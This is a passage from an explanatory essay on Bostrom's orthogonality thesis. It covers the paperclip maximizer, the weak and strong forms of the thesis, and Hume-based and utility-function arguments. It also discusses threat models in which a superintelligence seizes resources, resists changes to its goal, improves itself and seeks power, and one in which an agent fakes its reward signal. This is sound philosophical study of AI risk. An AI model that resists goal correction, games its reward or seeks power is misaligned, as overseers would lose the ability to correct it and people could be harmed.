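# Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis: Intelligence, Final Goals, and What Follows for Intelligence Explosions, Suboptimal Alignment and S-Risks

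## Intelligence, final goals and the question Bostrom asked

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a possible mind could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and most people encounter it in arguments about whether very capable AI systems would be dangerous.

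Bostrom argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily be wise enough to treat it well, though it is common and natural to think so. He lists traits we tend to associate with intellectual development in people, such as scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others, a taste for refined culture, humility and a lack of interest in piling up possessions, and warns against assuming that a far more intelligent machine would share any of them. He accepts that people might, with deliberate effort, build a machine that did. But he thinks a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi is just as possible, and would probably be easier to build.

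The common thought conflates working out what is right with caring about it. Nine years earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already granted that, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligent machine could answer them more accurately than people can. He did not think this made the machine safe, because its designers would still have to give it its original motives. So the question is whether intelligence brings good aims with it, and Bostrom argues that it need not.

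### The terms

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is finding steps that lead to a given end, whatever that end is. His definition is narrower than ordinary usage, in which the word carries some praise and we hesitate to apply it to someone who plans brilliantly for a ridiculous end. In Bostrom's sense, a locksmith and a burglar who are equally good at getting through a door are equally intelligent in that respect, even though their goals differ.

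Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning seems to include a capacity for getting the facts right, since nobody plans well on false beliefs, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). Philosophers have challenged the orthogonality thesis partly over whether there are moral facts to get right and whether knowing them would move an agent to act.

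An agent here is any person or machine that acts to bring about outcomes. It pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help it achieve other goals. A woman might work overtime to pay for a flight to see her sister. If she wants to see her sister for its own sake, that goal is final, and the overtime, the money and the flight are instrumental. Bostrom's own example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people with quite different lives all have reason to, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of what they do want.

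People often do not know precisely what their final goals are, and Bostrom suggests that we may have no single top goal, only competing drives and ideals. A machine might be different, because its builders could give it one explicit goal that ranks above everything else.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how far they satisfy an agent's final goals. Someone choosing a flat uses a rough utility function if they give each flat points for low rent, good light and a short commute, then take the one with the most points. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adds up the results. Economists call this total the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest total.

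Superintelligence is intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. Bostrom excludes Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because it could do only one thing. He also excludes large companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as an intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks. You cannot, for instance, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would run on one digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

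Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. Earlier writers called something close to this "friendliness". A taxi driver who is paid by the mile and takes a longer route than necessary is misaligned with his passenger, even though he may drive well. What the makers want can also differ from what everyone else wants. Bostrom counted it as a failure if developers built a superintelligence that served only them or whoever paid for it.

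### The paperclip maximizer

The stock example in this literature is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom introduced it in the 2003 paper, adding that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used it to illustrate what might happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake. The machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It bears humans no malice, but it can use the matter and energy they depend on, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them alone.

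In *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry written with others, the American AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the machine's utility function. The score is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that each last a minute score 600 in total, and twenty score 1,200. The score has no upper limit, so the machine never has enough paperclips. Suppose it must choose between a factory that will certainly produce 400 paperclips and a riskier one with an even chance of producing 1,000 or none. If all the paperclips would last equally long, it chooses the riskier factory, because half of 1,000 is more than 400. The machine doesn't have to calculate perfectly. Yudkowsky notes that it only has to always prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects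 to lead to more paperclips.

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry from LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, mirrored on GreaterWrong, explains why the example uses paperclips. Nobody is likely to build a machine to maximize them, and they arouse no strong feelings, as curing cancer or winning a war would. The entry also addresses the reaction that such a machine sounds more like super-stupidity than superintelligence. A human who gave up life, love and variety for paperclips would be stupid, but the machine never had those goals, so it has not failed at anything it was trying to do. Because the example is so unlikely, it can show only that a certain sort of mind is conceivable, and it is no evidence about what AI developers will produce.

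Sources disagree about who came up with the paperclip example. An older version of LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry credited Bostrom's 2003 paper. The GreaterWrong text of the entry now credits Yudkowsky, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. The earliest message anyone seems to have found dates from March 2003, about five months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden. Authors write conference papers well in advance, so the dates do not show who thought of the example first.

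Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had another failure in mind, in which the makers give the AI a different goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human. Researchers now call the first an outer alignment failure and the second an inner alignment failure. Both could produce the same machine, but stating the goal more carefully would prevent only the first.

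### Reading human motives into machines

Bostrom begins the 2012 paper with a warning about anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that are not human. Picture a space that contains every possible mind. All human minds together form a small and fairly tight cluster within it. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the bawdy British television comedian, strike us as about as far apart as two people can be, but that is because we set our scale by other humans. Put their brains side by side and you might not be able to tell which was whose. A microscope would strengthen the impression, since it would reveal the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. (A footnote concedes that differences which look small can matter greatly to how a brain works.)

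Bostrom illustrates the error with a passage from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a separate evolutionary history has no reason to desire a human woman. The artist presumably never asked what such a creature would find attractive. He treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of hers that any onlooker would notice, when it depended on the onlooker's mind.

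Someone who expects a superintelligence simply to see that human life is precious may be making the same mistake. Moral realists, however, hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and for them the value of a life is unlike the allure of a torn dress. The magazine cover illustrates the error, but it doesn't show whether this expectation is an example of it.

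An AI could be stranger than the alien. Bostrom points out that the alien evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or its young. Members of a social species might also be loyal to the group and resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. Its only fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

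The warning also applies to pessimists. Films about robots that rebel against their masters rest on the assumption that a machine would resent servitude as a person would. Bostrom sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to "liberate" itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has similarly objected to calling the paperclip maximizer a psychopath, because a psychopath departs from human norms, which never applied to the machine.

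Bostrom notes an exception. A digital mind made by copying a particular human brain in fine detail might inherit that person's motives, and might keep some of them even after enhancement made it superintelligent, though the copying or the enhancement could also corrupt them. So how far a machine lies from the human cluster in mind space depends on how people make it. The picture of mind space is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have human motives, but it doesn't show which region developers will reach.

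### From early warnings to a named thesis

Such worries are older than the thesis. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the LessWrong user lukeprog (2012) collected early examples. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere with every part of human life and lobotomize those who resist. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good foresaw machines that design better machines, and wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". There would be no need to give them this aim if intelligence alone produced it.

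Yudkowsky made the problem a subject in its own right. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length work, he tried to describe the design of a benevolent AI and analysed how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology. His 2008 chapter brought the argument to a wider academic readership. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still be harmful, and that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain shared tendencies unless their designers counteracted them.

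Bostrom brought the two lines together in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal, in May 2012. He separated a claim about ends, the orthogonality thesis, from a claim about means, the instrumental convergence thesis, and credited Omohundro with pioneering work on the second. The paper is short, and Bostrom describes its arguments for both theses as brief. In April of that year, a reviewer at Philosophical Disquisitions complained that none of the arguments was detailed enough, and that Bostrom had mostly answered objections to orthogonality without formally defending it.

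The book *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) brought these ideas to the general public. It reached seventeenth place on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it or echoed its warnings.

### The chain of reasoning

The thesis mattered to these readers because it was the first step in a longer argument. Its claim that almost any goal is possible for a highly intelligent machine is modest by itself, and people who doubt the later steps can accept it. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step he denied, Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

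The next claim is that the same means serve many different goals. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and controls more resources. This is how a goal that is merely indifferent to people becomes dangerous. In the wording Caplan was answering, the paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

The third claim is that self-improvement makes a machine more capable without correcting its goal. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and that each improvement would make further ones possible. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to improve itself, since a smarter machine could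 make more paperclips. But it would judge every change to itself by how many paperclips it expected to result, so it would rate a change to its goal poorly.

The last claim is that some possible futures are worse than extinction. Good had touched on this comparison by 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. He reasoned that if machines that were not conscious replaced humanity, the world would go on in a complex way with nobody there to be interested, and its value would be zero. He judged that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in pomp, had a value below zero and were therefore worse than a world without consciousness. A future in which a superintelligence filled space with minds in misery would have a far lower value still, and the risk of suffering on that astronomical scale is now called s-risk.

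## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and what it does not

Bostrom first describes the thesis as a graph, in which intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at a right angle, and each point on the graph represents a possible artificial agent. The graph is only a rough aid because goals have no natural order. For example, counting sand belongs neither above nor below curing malaria. Bostrom's plainer wording is more exact and says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He qualifies this claim with "more or less" and "in principle".

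Bostrom uses "in principle" to mean that the combination is logically possible. An agent counts if its description contains no contradiction, even if nobody ever has the skill or motive to build it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal" might not be easy in practice, even if we already knew how to build the intelligent part. The caveat applies to bad goals as well as good ones, so someone who set out to build a paperclip maximizer might fail too.

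"More or less" leaves room for exceptions, and Bostrom mentions three. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A thermostat, for example, can't have the goal of distributing the world's wealth fairly. A goal may also belong to an agent only if the agent uses it to make decisions. If a programmer saved the sentence "end world hunger" in a chess program's memory but no part of the program used it, the program's only goal would still be to win at chess. Finally, an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

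Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote a longer defence, *General purpose intelligence*, in which he concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent might want to be an idiot, or to impress people who want it to be one. It might want to prove a statement that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, the more intelligent agent it could become would be unable to prove, so the statement would change with every gain in intelligence. Armstrong sets these goals aside. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent would need five years to check each time.

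He also drops the phrase "freely vary", since it suggests a single agent moving around the graph, and he leaves out low intelligence, because it is easy to make an agent less intelligent. He then claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of manageable complexity and doesn't concern the agent's intelligence. These exclusions barely weaken the thesis, because worries about AI don't depend on extremely complex goals.

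### Three claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims that need quite different evidence. The weak form is that for almost any goal an agent can pursue at all, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. Yudkowsky sets it out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He reasons that a mind could work out how to make a lot of paperclips, so some possible mind does this work because it wants paperclips.

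The weak form is easy to confuse with a claim about the internal structure of particular machines. *Orthogonality is Expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the thesis as the assumption that an AI system's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart". A commenter objected that, in the version he knew, the thesis is that for any goal, there exists a possible AI that will try to carry it out. If engineers found a system whose skills and goals were so entangled that nobody could change one without ruining the other, it would be a counterexample to the claim about factoring but not to the weak form, because another system could have a different goal.

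To refute the weak form, a critic would have to name a coherent goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. Armstrong points out that even a society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal, and had a million years and enormous resources, would have to fail. No reward training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent either. He adds that people who deny the thesis usually mean something much stronger, that all the superintelligences we could build would converge on a small set of goals, often the morally right ones. One missing goal would contradict the thesis but still leave thousands of dangerous goals available.

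In the strong form of the thesis, Yudkowsky claims that such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the difficulty of its goal requires. The space of possible minds is huge and presumably includes one that believes two plus two is five, but that belief would cause errors whenever the mind had to build a bridge or balance an account, unless its designer added elaborate patches. Yudkowsky claims that a final goal of making paperclips would not handicap an agent in this way.

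The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximizer could stay devoted to paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot also made it worse at science or strategy. The weak form might still be true, since the impaired maximizer could still exist. But the maximizer would be at a disadvantage against a rival with equal resources and a goal that needed no blind spot, which matters a lot for predicting which machines could end up in control.

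In the comments beneath the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on how large a handicap would count against the thesis. Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the maximizer's efficiency would have to get ever closer to the best possible as systems grew more sophisticated. Yudkowsky had put his confidence in the thesis at 99%. Christiano thought this far too high even if the threshold were only 50% efficiency, where he would say "very likely". If the thesis failed, he thought, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so efficient machines might be able to pursue many goals but not ours.

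Neither form of the thesis covers what people can build. The Arbital article uses the term "implementation dependence" for the separate claim that the methods available to humans are varied enough to produce both aligned and misaligned AIs. Yudkowsky calls this the core of the policy argument that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible. Logical possibility alone wouldn't establish implementation dependence, because a logically possible design might be one that no laboratory can build.

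The probability claim, which goes further again, is that the AI systems people actually build are likely to have goals that are bad for humans. Evidence for or against it has to come from what developers want, how well their methods instil it, and what their tests catch. Even if Bostrom's thesis and Yudkowsky's strong form were both true, the probability claim would be false if developers intended decent goals and reliably produced them. Bostrom lists competent design as one way to predict a superintelligence's behaviour. If its makers can engineer a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and we can learn something about the goal in advance by asking who will build the machine and what they want from it.

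Putting a number on the probability requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each goal before one looks at the particular machine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a mathematical study of when slightly wrong goals can lead to catastrophe, does not supply a prior, and explains why an obvious candidate fails. A simplicity prior gives more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves the probability, a goal that takes ten bits to write in one programming language gets a weight of one in 1,024. In a language with a ready-made symbol for it, the same goal might take one bit and get a weight of one half. By choosing the language, or strictly the idealised computer that reads it, one can make the probability of a given goal as large or as small as one likes. A usable answer would require knowing which language a training process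 in effect uses, and the orthogonality thesis contains no information about training.

### Hard cases

Both the weak and strong forms of the thesis exclude some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No arrangement of apples would satisfy this goal, so a brilliant agent would do exactly as badly as a dim one. Their failure would not be evidence about whether intelligence restricts goals, because the goal contradicts itself.

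A goal can also be consistent but intractable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different string. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants a standard hash of the universe's entire quantum state to be zero as often as possible. We couldn't do this however much somebody paid us. The agent could not record the state of the universe, and even if it could, it would have no way to tell which of its actions brought the hash closer to zero. This is compatible with the strong form of the thesis, which is the claim that agents are as tractable as their goals.

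"Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips" fails for a different reason. It specifies how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve. Yudkowsky concedes that the thesis doesn't cover goals like this. It covers goals about how the world should turn out, provided the agent can use any method to achieve them. Helping a neighbour purely out of love might fall outside it too, because an agent that helped for any other reason would not have achieved the goal.

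Some agent designs can have only a narrower range of goals than the thesis might suggest, and AIXI-tl is one example. AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of a perfect agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI-tl is a version that a computer could run in theory, given an absurd amount of time. According to Yudkowsky, its goals can only be direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. You could set it to maximize the reward it receives for diamonds, but it would be hard to give it the goal that diamonds exist. If it could fake the signal, its goal would give it no reason not to. This doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis, which requires only that some possible agent has diamonds as its goal.

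Armstrong writes that AIXI-tl and similar designs work for whatever utility function one plugs in. This holds for any utility function that scores the agent's inputs, but not for one that scores the world behind them. Armstrong uses designs of this kind to show that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true in the extreme theoretical case, but they show this only for goals about inputs. Goals about real diamonds or real people need a different example.

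Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be true in practice, which means it could turn out false. With so many exclusions, it would be true by definition if its defenders could dismiss any troublesome goal as intractable. He therefore says that a goal's difficulty includes only the difficulty of finding actions in the world that achieve it. If a machine could easily ensure that it would go on valuing kindness but could not ensure that it would go on valuing paperclips, he would count that as evidence against orthogonality.

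### The man who ignored Tuesdays

Bostrom uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to answer the common intuition that an agent with a ridiculous final goal can't be intelligent. A man cares a great deal about his future pleasures and pains, and cares about every day equally, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone, but before then he will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on another day.

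Suppose he needs an operation. He will book it for a Tuesday and refuse the anaesthetic if it might give him a mild headache on Wednesday. He may plan all this very competently, finding the right surgeon at a good price. He may even foresee that he will beg for the anaesthetic on the day, and arrange for the staff to ignore him.

Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that. His argument requires only that the man could still be intelligent, since his predictions and plans may be faultless. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains how philosophers and economists use the word "rational" differently. Philosophers sometimes judge a person's aims, so they might call someone irrational if his great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Economists usually ask only whether a person's preferences are logically ordered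 and whether he acts on them, so the grass-counter may be as rational as anyone by their standard. Bostrom's notion of intelligence is close to the economists' standard, but it also requires the agent to be good at getting what it wants.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, uses the same example against the thesis, arguing that if the man were fully rational he would start to care about his pains equally on all days. Bostrom can accept this. He allows that there may be moral facts which move anyone who fully understands them, and says that the thesis could still hold if an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. The disagreement is about whether an agent can have the first ability without the second. If the reasoning that makes someone a good planner also produces the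 insight that Tuesday's pain matters, then a sufficiently good planner would have that insight, and Bostrom's defence would fail.

Defining intelligence to require sensible aims would not change what a system can do. The paperclip maximizer would no longer count as intelligent, but it would be just as able to build factories. Bostrom prefers the narrow definition because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system can greatly influence the world even if it fails every philosophical standard of reason or morality.

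### From possible to likely

Critics accuse advocates of the thesis of defending the weak form, that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, and then arguing as if they had shown the probability claim, that it probably will. People on LessWrong call this sort of move a motte and bailey, where the motte is the claim that is easier to defend and the bailey is the more ambitious one.

The word "orthogonal" makes the thesis easy to misread, because statisticians often use it to mean uncorrelated. A reader who takes it that way will think Bostrom means that an agent's intelligence is no guide to its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reads him in much this way. It dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because, on its reading, they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs.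 This may be a good objection to a claim about how minds develop, but the weak form of the thesis is not such a claim. Bostrom could hardly believe that intelligence and goals are completely unconnected, since he also thinks that machines with simple goals would be easier to build.

Short summaries add to the confusion by grouping different claims together. In explaining the thesis to Caplan, Yudkowsky listed four statements under "orthogonality": that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that means-ends reasoning can find the means to a freely chosen end, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism, a view about how moral judgement motivates, is false. Caplan accepted the statement about niceness, found the others too full of jargon to judge, and wrongly assumed that all four meant roughly the same thing. If only three goals were possible for a superintelligence and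 one of them was cruel, AIs would not be automatically nice, but intelligence could not serve every compact goal.

*Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose calling the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". She considers it false if it is about how often particular pairings of intelligence and goal will occur, and trivial if it is only about which pairings could exist. A commenter who accepts the thesis similarly complains that it is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

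The philosophers Müller and Cannon reached a similar conclusion when they reconstructed the standard argument for existential risk. Its premises are that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a summary for LessWrong readers, they explain that these premises imply that a superintelligence "might" have a goal at odds with human existence. Concluding that it "probably" would have such a goal requires another premise.

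The most common reply is that the thesis was only meant to remove a false reassurance. Armstrong says at the start of his paper that he wants to counter the instinct that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He will count the paper a success if people who believe this have to argue for it. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as an answer to the intuition that a superintelligence would find it stupid to pursue things that humans consider pointless. They write that none of this bears on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another.

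People have relied on that reassurance. The LessWrong reply to Belrose cites a document in which the young Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence so that it could discover the meaning of life and bring it about. He later changed his mind. Some commenters were unimpressed. One noted that there were other ways to reject the old argument, and that an optimist could use the thesis too, because if an AI can have any goal, we "just" need to build one that improves the world. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky likewise concludes from orthogonality that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also that if we get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

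The reply works as a defence of the thesis, but it doesn't cover every use of it. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists orthogonality as the first of three sources of lethal danger. The entry includes the qualifier "in principle", but a hurried reader could easily take it for a forecast. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom moves from what is possible to what is likely within a few lines. He thinks a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than a benevolent one, so he suggests that, without special effort, the first superintelligence may have some random or simplistic goal of this kind.

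That inference isn't a fallacy, because it includes a further premise about which goals are easy to build. But that premise needs a separate defence, which the thesis doesn't provide, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't share it. They think gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated adjustments that trains modern AI systems, makes it disproportionately easy to instil complex, weird and unintended preferences. They too expect bad goals, but for nearly the opposite reason, and they say this point has nothing to do with orthogonality.

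If the weak form is true, it rules out the belief that every superintelligence must be kind, but not the belief that developers will probably manage to build kind ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) keeps to this distinction by stating the thesis as the claim that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal, whether human welfare or an aversion to power. It argues that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we should not be extremely confident, before we deploy a very capable agent, that it won't seek power.

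## Arguments for the thesis

### Hume on belief and desire

The oldest support for the thesis comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A woman who believes the kettle is boiling will get up only if she also wants tea, or wants the noise to stop. Hume held that the same is true of beliefs about what it would be good to do.

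Bostrom uses Hume's theory of motivation to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, for instance that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives. If both claims are true, high intelligence rules out some final goals. But if Hume was right, a machine could correctly believe that cruelty is wrong and not care. The theory therefore answers one objection to the weak form of the thesis. It doesn't establish that a brilliant and cruel machine is possible, and it has no bearing on how likely anyone is to build one.

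Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold without it. First, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. A gambler may believe he ought to visit his mother, and feel moved by that belief, yet still spend every evening at the card table. Second, an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate. It might predict exactly which acts people will call wrong without itself believing that anything is wrong. Third, a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate humans would not apply to it. Bostrom adds that this would support the thesis only if someone could build the machine to pursue any given goal.

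Bostrom offers these as possibilities and doesn't try to show that any of them is actual. A critic could reject the first two together by arguing that moral understanding comes with intelligence and outweighs every other desire, but this is a much stronger claim than saying that beliefs sometimes motivate action.

Yudkowsky starts from a different observation of Hume's, that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. His Arbital article needs only a weak version of this: a mind can settle factual questions without first settling any questions of value. "How many paperclips will result if I do this?" is a factual question, and a paperclip maximizer could choose all its actions by answering questions of that kind. It could take a person apart for raw material without judging what human life is worth. Its behaviour therefore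 wouldn't show that morality is arbitrary, and Yudkowsky concludes that the thesis doesn't require moral relativism.

Yudkowsky himself points out a gap in this argument. An efficient agent also has to decide which experiments to run and what to think about, and these choices seem to depend on its values, so a machine with no curiosity might be a poor scientist. He answers that the paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism because the knowledge would help it make paperclips. If we can see that a curious agent would end up with more paperclips, a machine at least as clever as us can see it too, and it will investigate just as widely. This reply is meant to support the strong form of the thesis by showing that the odd goal does not handicap the agent.

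### The alien's offer

Yudkowsky also asks us to imagine an alien coming to Earth and credibly offering a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make.

1. We could work out how to make a great many paperclips. We would ask how many a given plan would produce, and search for plans that produce a lot, and neither task would be unusually hard.
2. This reasoning works equally well whatever the reasoner's motive for doing it.
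3. So there could be an agent that does the same reasoning because it wants paperclips, without anyone paying it.

People who accepted the offer would not only make paperclips but also grow food, open mines, fund research and settle disputes that were holding up production. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could understand equally well why these activities were useful.

The first premise shows only that the problem can be solved. The argument depends mainly on the second, and if that premise is true without exception, it supports the strong form as well as the weak one, because the agent would need nothing that the paid humans lack. A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that the argument shows this much. He thought it compared how hard it is to achieve different goals, when the question is how hard it is to have them. A woman who makes paperclips for money has a reason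 that makes sense to her. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might need a blind spot that she doesn't, and the thought experiment doesn't rule this out. But the critic still needs to explain what the blind spot would be and why it would make the agent worse at engineering.

### Swapping the utility function

A more direct way to show that a certain kind of agent is possible is to write down a design for one. The standard design chooses among policies, which are general plans of action, by expected utility:

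best policy = the policy π with the highest value of Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows policy π, and U(o) is the score the utility function gives it. The Σ adds up the products of probability and score for all possible outcomes. The agent needs to predict outcomes to get P and to search for the policy with the highest total, but its final goal appears only in U.

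Suppose a machine has control of an empty steelworks and is considering three policies. It predicts the following:

| Policy | Expected paperclips | Expected happy people |
|---|---|---|
| Run the site as a paperclip factory | 90 million | 40 |
| Turn it into a hospital | 0 | 3,000 |
| Give half the site to each | 50 million | 1,200 |

The figure of 90 million comes from a 90% chance that the factory makes 100 million paperclips and a 10% chance that the furnace fails and the factory makes none. The machine chooses the factory if U counts paperclips and the hospital if U counts happy people. Both choices use the same predictions from the table and the same procedure for picking the highest number. A machine whose utility function deducted a point for every happy person would also choose the factory, again without new predictions.

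Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true of any AI with this design if its programmers write the utility function, because they could write a different one. But he notes that many possible designs, including neural networks, have no separate component for the goal, and neither do humans. The example establishes the weak form of the thesis for the goals such an agent could evaluate, but does not show whether practical machines would resemble that agent.

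AIXI, an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the extreme case of this design. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. It uses these programs to predict the rewards from each course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Armstrong writes that no other agent is better at obtaining its reward, apart from a finite constant.

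AIXI can predict everything because it has unlimited computing power, but a real machine has to leave things out, and what it can leave out depends on its goal. The steelworks machine needs to know about metallurgy to fill in the paperclip column of the table, and about medicine to fill in the other column. If it had room for only one subject, it would learn the one that served its goal, and if someone then replaced that goal, it would plan badly until it had learned the other subject. This is consistent with the weak form of the thesis, since a different machine could have studied medicine from the start. But we can't infer from AIXI that goals make no difference to efficiency.

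Christiano thought the case of agents with unlimited computing power was the only robust argument for the thesis, and that it did not apply to efficiency. He suggested some ways efficiency might depend on the goal. A powerful system might contain many internal processes, some of which would spread through it whether or not they served its overall goal. Keeping them in check would take constant effort, and a system whose only goal was to expand its own influence might need less. Alternatively, a goal that took up a tiny fraction of a system's memory might be able to guide only its large-scale behaviour, so a system with a complex goal would have to do slightly more work. He offered these as guesses, and thought it more important that "we really don't know what's going on here".

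Yudkowsky replies that anyone who relies on this gap must make a specific claim, such as that engineers could make an efficient agent that protects all sapient life but not an efficient one that makes paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect that. He also points out that theorists have been describing less extravagant agents, whose designers can still choose any utility function. Some of these agents can rewrite their own code and would keep their goals when they did so, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But as of early 2017, these agents were still very far from practical, because the computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size 5 took 2 to the power of 32 steps, or about four billion, a statement of size 6 would take 2 to the power of 64, or about 18 billion billion.

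### Armstrong's three steps

In *General purpose intelligence* (*Analysis and Metaphysics*, 2013), Armstrong tries to extend the argument from idealised agents to machines that people could build. He begins with suggestive examples from human history. Great scientists have been left-wing (Oppenheimer) and right-wing (von Neumann), humane (Darwin) and vindictive (Newton), and a few did terrible things, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments. However, these scientists were all human, so they are weak evidence about minds in general.

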